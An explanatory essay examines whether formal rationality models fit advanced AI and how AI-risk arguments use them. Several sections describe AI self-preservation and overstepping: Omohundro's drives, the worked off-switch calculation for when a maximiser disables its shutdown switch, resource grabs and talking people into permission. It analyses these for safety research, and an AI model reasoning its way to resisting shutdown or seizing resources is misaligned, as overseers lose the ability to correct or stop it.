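# Do formal models of rationality describe the intelligence that matters for AI safety?

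## Formal models of rational thought and choice

Formal models of rationality are mathematical accounts of how an ideal thinker would reason and choose. They fall into two families, logic and decision theory. Logic covers which statements must be true if certain others are. Decision theory covers choice when the outcome is uncertain, using probabilities (how likely each outcome is) and utilities (how much the agent wants it). An agent here is anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists developed most of these models between the 1850s and the 1950s, mainly with people in mind.

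AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, adopted these formal models. Many of its predictions treat a capable enough system as an ideal reasoner, one that draws every valid conclusion, holds consistent probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Researchers disagree about whether real intelligence closely resembles this ideal, or comes to resemble it as it grows. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a surprising amount comes from people using "rational" and "coherent" to mean different things, so the definitions need care.

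### Logic and the laws of thought

The English mathematician George Boole, in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), set out to find the laws the mind follows when it reasons and to write them as algebra. In his notation, a letter stands for a class of things, and two letters side by side stand for whatever belongs to both classes. If x is the class of states and y the class of things with a monarch, then xy is the class of monarchies and x − xy is the class of states without a monarch. Most of school algebra carries over. For example, xy = yx, because it makes no difference whether one picks out the states first or the things with a monarch first. But picking out the states from among the states just gives the states again, so xx = x, or x² = x, a rule that only two ordinary numbers obey, 0 and 1. Boole therefore took an algebra in which every letter has the value 0 or 1, and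 used its rules as the rules of logic. If 1 stands for everything and 0 for nothing, then 1 − x is everything that is not x, and x² = x, rearranged as x(1 − x) = 0, means that nothing is both x and not x.

The same two values serve for whole statements. Boole noticed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, that one can read x = 1 as "x is true" and x = 0 as "x is false". Logicians call truth and falsity the two truth values. In classical logic every statement has exactly one of them, and the truth value of a statement built with "and", "or" or "not" depends only on its parts: "P and Q" is true when both parts are, "P or Q" when at least one is, "not P" when P is false. (What people now call Boolean algebra is a later version by William Stanley Jevons, which Boole rejected in their correspondence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*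 notes.)

Logic in Action's *Propositional Logic* defines an inference as valid when its conclusion is true in every situation where all its premises are true. In one of its examples, the premises are that you will get better if you take the medication and that you are not getting better, and the conclusion is that you have not taken it. We can check this by going through the four combinations of true and false for "you take it" and "you get better". The "if" premise rules out the case where you take it and do not get better, and the second premise rules out both cases where you get better. In the one remaining case, you have not taken the medication. It would be invalid to infer from the same "if" premise that you will not get better because you have not taken the medication, since you might recover on your own. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so the first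 inference is valid even if the medication does not work.

Oxford University Press' *Propositional Logic* defines statements as consistent when at least one case makes them all true. "If you take it you get better", "you took it" and "you did not get better" are inconsistent because no case makes all three true. An ideal logical reasoner therefore believes everything that validly follows from its beliefs, and its beliefs are always consistent.

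Logic can show that beliefs conflict, but it doesn't help in deciding which one to give up. A doctor who trusts a drug, watched the patient swallow it and then finds the patient no better has three beliefs that cannot all be true, and could doubt the drug, the swallowing or the examination. The philosopher Harman (1984) made the general point that reasoning should not be identified with proof, because reasoning is a procedure for revising one's view and drops beliefs as well as adding them.

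Boole believed that he was describing the mind, and that he didn't need many observations to do so because he thought one clear example could reveal a general law of thought. Yet he knew that people often reason badly, and by his last chapter he was calling his laws "the laws of right reasoning only". Later logicians kept the algebra and mostly lost interest in the psychology. Gottlob Frege, who published the first modern axioms for logic in 1879, held that logical laws prescribe how people ought to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* treats this view as still open to question.

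### Probabilities and preferences

Most decisions depend on statements that we can't confidently label true or false. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't know whether it will rain. Probability theory represents this uncertainty with numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A set of probabilities is coherent if each lies between 0 and 1, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. A person who assigns 60% to rain and 60% to no rain breaks these rules. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, losing 20 cents either way. Coherent probabilities can still be unreasonable, because these rules are the only requirements. A person who is 99% sure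 that the moon is made of cheese is coherent as long as they assign 1% to its being made of something else.

Decision theorists often interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics does not require this. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 theorem is central to the subject, worked with objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel.

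Their theorem answers a question about measurement. If all one knows is that an agent ranks A above B above C, any three descending numbers will represent the ranking, and they carry no information about whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought in lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances, and asked what preferences over lotteries must be like before the numbers mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four conditions, the preference axioms, which in plain words come to this:

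- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: an agent that likes A at least as much as B still does so after someone mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

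Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a utility such that the agent always favours the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, and we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Continuity guarantees that the agent finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. If that gamble is a 70% chance of A, otherwise C, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Now suppose the agent must choose between two gambles it has never seen. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. An 80% chance of A, otherwise C, has an expected utility of 0.80, so the agent takes the coin toss.

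The agent must prefer the coin toss because independence lets us replace B in it with anything the agent finds equally good, such as the 70% gamble. The coin toss then gives a 50% chance of A outright plus half of a 70% chance, which makes an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C. This is better than an 80% chance of A. The figure 0.85 is the chance of A that would make a plain gamble between A and C as attractive as the coin toss, not an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. If the agent had been indifferent at 50% instead of 70%, the coin toss would have been equivalent to a 75% chance of A, and the agent would have preferred the 80% gamble.

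The utility scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the utilities of A, B and C become 5, 3.8 and 1, those of the two gambles become 4.4 and 4.2, and the agent makes the same choices. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and the theorem provides no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. The theorem also places no limit on what A, B and C can be.

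All four axioms have critics. Completeness requires an agent to have a view on whether two more literate people are better or worse than two more people who live to sixty, and it is not obvious that a rational agent must have one. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, which would violate continuity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. In a lottery problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people make a pair of choices that violates independence. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept one at a time, but that together are certain to leave it worse off.

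A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit doesn't know the probabilities of different weather the way a gambler knows the odds at roulette. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. If you would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, you evidently think heads is more likely. Savage's theorem generalizes this observation. It shows that preferences satisfying his longer list of axioms determine exactly one set of probabilities, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale. The theorem requires the agent to have preferences over an enormous range of imaginary acts, including one that results in a wet walk whether or not it rains.

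### Ought, as-if and explicit

Someone who says that an agent maximises expected utility may be making any of three claims.

The normative claim is that agents ought to choose this way. Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an essay that prepares readers for arguments about superintelligent machines, presents logic, probability theory and decision theory as laws in this sense. People often break these laws, but when they do, they end up with fewer true beliefs or achieve fewer of their goals.

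The as-if claim is that the agent's choices, seen from outside, fit some utility function. Arbital's online introduction, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates this with a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives; a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves 1; training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100. If Robert could not save more lives by reallocating the money, then his choices fit some fixed price per life, leaving aside options too large for his budget. For example, if he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, then his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well. Robert need not have any such price in mind. He may find the idea of pricing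 a life repugnant and simply adjust his list of purchases until he cannot improve it.

An explicit maximiser represents a utility function internally and searches for actions that score well on it, much as a conventional chess program scores positions and looks for moves that lead to high scores.

The difference matters most for prediction. Suppose Robert inherited his spending list from a clever predecessor and just follows it. A price of $550,000 a life still fits everything he has done, but it may not help predict what he will do if he is offered a treatment that is not on the list. An explicit maximiser would apply the same calculation to the new treatment, and might look for treatments nobody had offered. An as-if model that fits past choices well supports forecasts about new circumstances only if whatever produced those choices will continue in the same pattern.

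An as-if claim has content only when someone has fixed in advance what counts as the same outcome. In an example Arbital borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. These preferences appear to violate transitivity, but an observer could always say that the traveller enjoys taxis, or that San Francisco after San Jose is a different outcome from San Francisco after lunch. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, arguing that if the context changes how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the context. Taken far enough, this approach makes every possible course of behaviour fit some utility function, so the fit has no predictive value.

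Completeness has a similar weakness. Some economists hold that a preference is just a disposition to choose. On that definition, any agent that must choose between two options satisfies completeness automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can choose without having such a judgement. A program that always outputs an answer therefore has complete preferences under the first definition, but quite possibly not under the second.

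Ideal models can still be useful. Boole noted that astronomers calculate the effects of gravity by treating the planets as perfect spheres, and he thought that general propositions in science come closer to the exact truth as real objects come closer to the ideal. For AI, the question is whether systems get closer to the ideal as they become more capable. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that researchers who try to make AI systems act on human values have traditionally assumed that they do, while accepting that people fall well short of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption and argue that rational agency neither requires expected utility maximisation nor consists in it.

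### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. Real decision-makers have limited time, information and ability to calculate. Simon proposed that they satisfice, meaning that they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. A house seller who decides to accept the first offer over $300,000 is satisficing. To maximise expected utility, the same seller would have to assign a probability to every sequence of future offers and a utility to every combination of price and delay, then work out the best rule for when to accept an offer.

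Machine-learning researchers often model people as noisy maximisers, using a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β sets how reliable the chooser is. In the worked example above, with gambles worth 0.85 and 0.80, a chooser with β = 0 picks each half the time, one with β = 20 picks the better gamble about 73% of the time, and one with β = 100 picks it more than 99% of the time. Random error does not describe the house seller, who responds to the same offers in the same way every time, and may pass up a better price every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise noisy models in general because people depart from the ideal in systematic ways, for instance by answering differently when someone rewords the same problem, and because many everyday decision problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly.

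Satisficing may well be the sensible policy when thinking uses time and other resources. Bounded optimality, a later and more exact version of this idea, means running the program that performs best given the machine's limits and its environment. Arbital concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people would have to regard a machine as coherent if it were so much more intelligent than they are that nobody could catch it in a self-defeating choice. This is reasonable advice for an outmatched observer, but it doesn't show that the machine is coherent, since errors that people cannot see may still change what the machine does.

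### Three things called coherence

The word "coherence" causes more trouble here than any other, because writers on AI use it for at least three properties.

Axiomatic coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices satisfy the preference axioms. It is a relation between choices, so a single choice cannot be coherent or incoherent in this sense. It does not depend on whether the agent achieves anything.

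Researchers can measure a system's consistency by giving it the same task many times and comparing the results. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and a model answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average answer is 110, which is 10 too high, and each answer is 10 away from that average. Statisticians usually square errors before averaging them. The average squared error here is 200, of which 100 comes from the overshoot and 100 from the variation. The share that comes from variation, here one half, is the model's error-incoherence. A model that answered 120 every time would be more consistent but less accurate, with an error-incoherence of zero and an average squared error of 400.

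Long-task competence is the ability to complete a task with many steps. Small failure rates compound quickly over such a task. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and any error is fatal, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its own errors can succeed far more often.

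Most of these properties can occur without the others. A program that ranks lotteries by a fixed formula can satisfy every axiom and be unable to book a train ticket. The chooser with β = 20 has a utility function but still takes the worse gamble about a quarter of the time. Many people violate independence in Allais's problem, and presumably some of them can build a house or run a hospital. The properties are still connected, because an agent whose preferences reverse halfway through a job will undo its own work. Long tasks therefore require some stability of aim, at least about what matters to the job, but this is a much weaker requirement than a complete and transitive ranking of every possible lottery.

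An AI system would have to complete many steps to take control of computers or money against its owners' wishes, which suggests that it would need long-task competence. It is much less clear that it would need nearly full axiomatic coherence, although some of the best-known arguments about such a system's goals assume it. High error-incoherence would make a system bad at scheming, but an erratic system in charge of something important can do a lot of damage without scheming.

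## How arguments about AI risk use these models

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic combines expected utility with some claims about goals. Its main sources are a paper by Steve Omohundro, another by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). None of them puts it in exactly this form, but their work adds up to roughly the following:

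1. Some AI systems will become far better than people at planning and at achieving goals.
2. Systems that capable will choose as expected utility maximisers do.
3. Their final goals, meaning what they pursue for its own sake, could be almost anything.
4. Almost any final goal gives an agent reason to keep running, to protect that goal from change and to acquire resources.
5. So a very capable system with a final goal that people did not want will do these things even when they harm people, and people may be unable to stop it.

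Only the claim about expected utility depends on the preference axioms, and some versions of the argument replace it with a weaker claim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) splits the argument into smaller claims. The one closest to the expected utility claim is that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods, which a system could do without satisfying all the axioms.

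### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. His example was a robot that plays chess. He claimed that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources from others. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

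Omohundro's derivation is easiest to follow in his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He then uses the expected utility theorem to argue that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is open to money pumps and similar exploitation. Competition pushes firms and animals to remove only the weaknesses that some competitor currently exploits. An AI that can inspect and rewrite its own program could look for all its possible weaknesses in advance, and would have a reason to repair any that didn't take too many resources to fix. Taken to the limit, this process produces a rational economic agent.

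That argument gives a system that acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Omohundro needs a system with an explicit utility function, because he wants to predict that the system will protect it, and he argues for this from self-modification. A system that rewrites itself risks damaging its own goal by accident, especially if the goal is buried in complicated code, and a damaged goal would misdirect everything the system did afterwards. So it has a reason to work out what its goal is, write it down clearly as a utility function and protect it. (Whether a program can prove that its rewritten self will be trustworthy is a separate and difficult problem.) Omohundro's other drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, follow more directly. A chess robot can't play chess if it is switched off, and more computers and energy would let it play more or better chess.

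Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and show it to its rivals so that they believe its threats. An agent's behavior also depends on what its utility function values. If the robot's goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins, it can raise the number without playing, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

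Omohundro's conclusion applies only to systems that fit his definition, which already includes a goal and a search for the best way to reach it. Within that limit it covers, as he says, sufficiently advanced systems of any design, including neural networks and theorem provers. It doesn't cover a program that answers questions extremely well without steering towards any outcome. The argument also depends heavily on self-modification. Without it, Omohundro can still argue that the system's behaviour will look consistent, but he has much less of an argument that the system will contain a utility function to defend.

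### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island or calculating the decimals of pi forever. By intelligence he means instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be superb at the planning that lets an agent change the world.

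Bostrom's orthogonality thesis relies only on the distinction between what an agent wants and how well it pursues it, not on the preference axioms. Decision theory already makes this distinction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies equally well to an agent that ranks more suffering above less. Bostrom is also explicit that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It denies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be kind, but it doesn't give the probability that a real project will produce a machine with a terrible goal. Estimating that probability would require knowing how AI systems come to have goals.

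The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. His example is that people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

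Most of the items on the list require fairly little theory. An agent whose goal lies in the future has some reason to stay in existence if it can see that it will be able to help achieve that goal. Bostrom adds that software that copies itself easily may place little value on the survival of any one copy. The prediction that such agents would try to acquire unlimited resources depends much more on whether they actually maximise. Bostrom illustrates it with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it has made exactly 32 good ones, and another inspection would raise this to 99.99%. If inspecting has no downside for it, an expected utility maximiser will keep inspecting, and will acquire more equipment to inspect with. An agent that satisfices in Simon's sense, and accepts 99% certainty, would have stopped already.

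Bostrom also notes that an agent may not find expansion worth the effort if it has no easy way to gather and use resources, or if it has rivals as powerful as itself. His most dramatic predictions concern what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. Later researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with theorems about which agents would seek power.

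### The off-switch calculation

In 2016 Omohundro put the case for self-protection in one sentence, which is also the subject of his blog post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He argued that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off, because it would then play no chess. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, which is simple enough to work through with numbers.

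Suppose an agent has a goal worth 100 units of utility, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first, in which case it gets 0. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 unit of utility but is certain to reach the goal, so it gets 100 − 1 = 99. An expected utility maximiser therefore disables the switch. More generally, for a goal worth V, a probability p of shutdown and a loss c from disabling the switch, disabling it is better whenever pV (here 10) is greater than c (here 1).

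The agent in this example doesn't need to hate being off or want to live. But the example leaves out several things, and changing the numbers can show how much each of them matters.

- **One stable goal.** Staying on is worth 100 only if the agent that stays on will still be pursuing the same goal. If there is only a 5% chance of that, leaving the switch alone is worth 4.5 and disabling it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent leaves it alone.
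- **No value placed on permission.** An agent that counts acting without permission as a loss of 20 gets 79 from disabling the switch, and prefers 90. Any loss greater than 9 is enough.
- **Comparing whole plans.** The plan is to disable the switch and then play chess. Its first step costs 1 and by itself achieves nothing. An agent that judges each action by its immediate result will never take that step, and neither will one that has no representation of the switch.
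- **No risk in trying.** If the attempt has a 10% chance of failing, and failure means that people switch the agent off at once, disabling the switch is worth 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89, which is slightly worse than doing nothing.
- **No substitute.** If another system would probably finish the job, so that the outcome after a shutdown is worth 95 instead of 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 99.5.

The incentive to disable an off switch also depends on how likely someone is to use it. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, and concludes that it will have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. If, as before, reaching the goal is worth 100 and disabling the switch subtracts 1, then with a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone reaches for the switch, leaving it alone is worth 99.9 and disabling it is worth 99. The incentive is strong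 when the job is long, interference is likely, and disabling the switch is easy and safe.

Placing a value on permission looks like the easiest of these to engineer. Omohundro was pessimistic about a similar solution. He said that a system given a revulsion to changing its own code would treat the revulsion as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it would not do itself. An agent that loses 20 for acting without permission might likewise do better by talking someone into giving permission. This worry is reasonable if respect for permission is a small addition to an agent that otherwise cares only about chess. It is weaker if the agent cares about people remaining in control, because tricking them would then itself count as a loss.

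The calculation requires much less than the full set of axioms. An agent will disable the switch if it sees that doing so would raise its chance of success from 90% to near certainty, and if it values that increase enough to outweigh the drawbacks. It could do this even if it had no settled preference in thousands of other choices, which would violate completeness. Evidence that AI systems break the preference axioms in experiments would therefore not show that they would let people switch them off.

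### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They are willing to accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because it would have what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, like that of a human mind but with much more ability in virtually every domain. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom defends it, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal.

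They then try each sense in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both, orthogonality becomes doubtful. Human beings reflect on their goals and sometimes change them and act on the change, so one would expect a mind that greatly exceeded ours to be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, the loss of control becomes doubtful. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is far better than any person at chess and Go, but it threatens nobody because it processes nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and take into account that electricity supplies and the opponent's psychology affect its chances. An adult who lets a child win at chess also steps outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of this kind of step would never ask whether winning is important.

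They illustrate the problem with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. On their reading, the standard argument requires that this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and can plan a bank robbery to bribe its opponent, but cannot think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They find this limit arbitrary.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a similar but narrower objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so no amount of computing power will lead it to plans outside that space. This is true of chess programs, and Omohundro opened himself to the objection by using one as his example. But the objection doesn't apply to a system whose designers let it search over actions in the wider world.

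The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A defender can concede nearly everything about what AlphaGo+++ can think. A system that plans to dominate the world must understand that people will suffer and will regard this as a violation of their rights, or it will fail to predict their resistance. Orthogonality requires that such thoughts need not change what the system is trying to do. The system might well ask itself whether to go on caring about Go, but if it answers by working out which choice leads to more victories at Go, the answer will be yes. Bostrom had similarly argued that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

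The argument for AI risk seems to avoid the charge of invalidity if both premises use the general sense of intelligence, the ability to understand and plan in virtually every domain, and orthogonality means that this ability does not determine what its owner wants. Müller and Cannon consider a system that has moral insight without being moved by it, and they reply that this needs its own argument. That is fair, but the sceptic needs an argument too. Humans sometimes revise their goals on reflection, but this doesn't show that every possible reflective mind would, or that it would revise them in a direction people would like.

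Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger for agents that do not have one fixed goal. The defence works because AlphaGo+++ judges any proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now. An agent with several vague and conflicting aims has no single standard to apply, and reflection may change what it wants, as it does with people. *The Superintelligent Will* accepts that people often seem content to let their values drift. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), an analysis of Bostrom's later book, notes that he answers possible objections to orthogonality by appealing to stable and overwhelming goals, and that he claims only that a superintelligence could have such goals. Whether AI systems will have them depends on how people build and train those systems. Müller and Cannon still accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people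 design or use it badly.

### Convergent rationality

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the AI researcher David Krueger named an often unstated assumption the convergent rationality thesis. AI systems tend to become more intelligent as they get more experience and more opportunity to reflect. According to this thesis, they also tend to become more rational, in the sense of choosing actions for the sake of their consequences. If the thesis is true, a system could become a goal-directed agent without anyone intending it. This is separate from the obvious point that companies may build such agents on purpose because they are useful.

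Omohundro's mechanism was self-modification. Yudkowsky's is broader, and Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* sets it out. Incoherent choices, the argument goes, correspond to visible waste, like the traveller's circular taxi rides. Any process strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent will tend to remove that waste when a better alternative is easy to compute. The process might be training, correction by programmers, or the agent's own repairs, and none of these requires knowledge of decision theory. Any remaining incoherence will be too subtle or too difficult to remove, so people should not expect to predict any large violation of coherence in advance. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the link between incoherence and loss on which this argument depends.

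Krueger thinks Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that already has a certain level of rationality. An agent will repair its circular preferences if it notices that it is losing money, minds losing it, and can change itself. A system that fails any of these conditions may keep its circular preferences, however much it knows. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in a system that already has a minimal amount of goal-directedness, but do not imply that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms.

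Training might supply the missing start. Some researchers worry that it could produce inner optimisers, which are processes inside a system that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one the trainers intended. Krueger regards this worry as a version of convergent rationality. A commenter on his post did not accept that thesis, but still thought that any safety strategy that relies on its being false should come with quite strong arguments against it, or with technology that makes it false. This seems right as advice about safety, but it concerns who should bear the risk of being wrong and isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

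The pressure also varies a great deal from one inconsistency to another. Suppose a travel-booking system would waste $50 on a circular trip once in every million bookings. The average loss is $0.00005 a booking, so a check that costs a tenth of a cent per booking costs twenty times what it saves. Bostrom argues, in the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving some of its probabilities incoherent, and saves the effort of fixing them. He adds that greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes, and cites the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after its larva settles permanently on a rock.

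Arbital accepts that harmless inconsistencies may survive, and that someone might get a powerful but incoherent system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power while preventing the system from modifying itself or building other agents. It advises developers that the coherence of advanced agents "should not be a load bearing premise" of a safe method unless there are other safeguards.

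If training and self-modification do push systems towards ideal rationality, they push hardest where inconsistency hurts performance and is easy to correct, and hardly at all on choices the system will never face.

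## Whether avoiding sure losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility

The idea that inconsistency hurts an agent comes mostly from money pumps. Suppose an agent has A but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. A trader can charge it $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C and $1 to swap C for A. The agent then has A again and is $3 poorer. This works whatever A, B and C are, as long as the agent values money.

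This agent never looks ahead. If it knew that only these three offers were coming, it could reason backwards from the last. It would pay to swap C for A, so accepting C would mean ending up with A after two more fees. It prefers B to A, so it would stop at B, having paid one fee for something it wanted. Philosophers have therefore looked for more elaborate money pumps that work on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

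A money pump leads the agent into a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Nobody else has to profit from the agent's loss. In an example from Arbital, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded. No single exchange rate explains her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she bought and got only 2 or 3 for each one she sold. Arbital uses the example to introduce a large family of "coherence theorems" that it says all point towards expected utility.

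If every departure from expected utility maximisation led to losses like these, and advanced AI avoided such losses, then advanced AI would choose as maximisers do. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks this argument into three premises:

- Money pumps support each of the four preference axioms, so only a maximiser is safe from sure losses.
- Advanced AI will avoid sure losses.
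- Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three as stated, but he thinks that each has a weaker version worth keeping.

### Pumps for independence and continuity

Circular preferences violate transitivity, the easiest axiom to defend by appeal to sure losses. Johan Gustafsson's book Money-Pump Arguments (2022) is the most thorough attempt to defend the other axioms in the same way.

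A simple pump for independence works like this. An agent prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris. But it also prefers a ticket that pays out Paris if a coin lands heads to a ticket that pays out Rome if it lands heads, when both pay nothing on tails. This violates independence, because the tickets differ only in what happens on heads. Give the agent the Rome ticket, and it will pay 1 to exchange it for the Paris ticket. If the coin lands tails, it has nothing and is 1 poorer. If the coin lands heads, it pays another 1 to exchange Paris for Rome, and is 2 poorer. It would have done better either way by keeping the original ticket. (An agent that looks ahead could again refuse the first exchange, so this pump also needs refining.)

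Continuity is harder to defend with a money pump, and according to Bales, nobody has produced one that guarantees a loss. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers an ordinary dinner to any gamble between an excellent dinner and death, however small the chance of death. Following Gustafsson, Bales shows that if this agent still prefers an excellent dinner minus a penny to an ordinary one, it will pay a penny to remove a risk of death from its excellent dinner, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or one in a trillion. Paying the same amount in each case may be strange, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a lower risk of death in return.

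He doubts that capable AI would avoid even these odd payments. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised such a system infinite value in return for £100 would probably fail, because giving £100 to a probable liar is unlikely to be the best way to pursue infinite value.

### What the theorems prove

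*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) makes a more basic objection. Writers on AI risk often cite theorems as proof that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems connect axioms about preferences with expected utility. Losses do not appear in any of them.

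Dutch book arguments show that someone with incoherent probabilities, such as a person who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But the arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of belief, also constrains only beliefs.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. According to the theorem, a policy (a rule for choosing an action after each possible observation) avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a chance above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't be used to show that an agent must have complete preferences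 to avoid domination.

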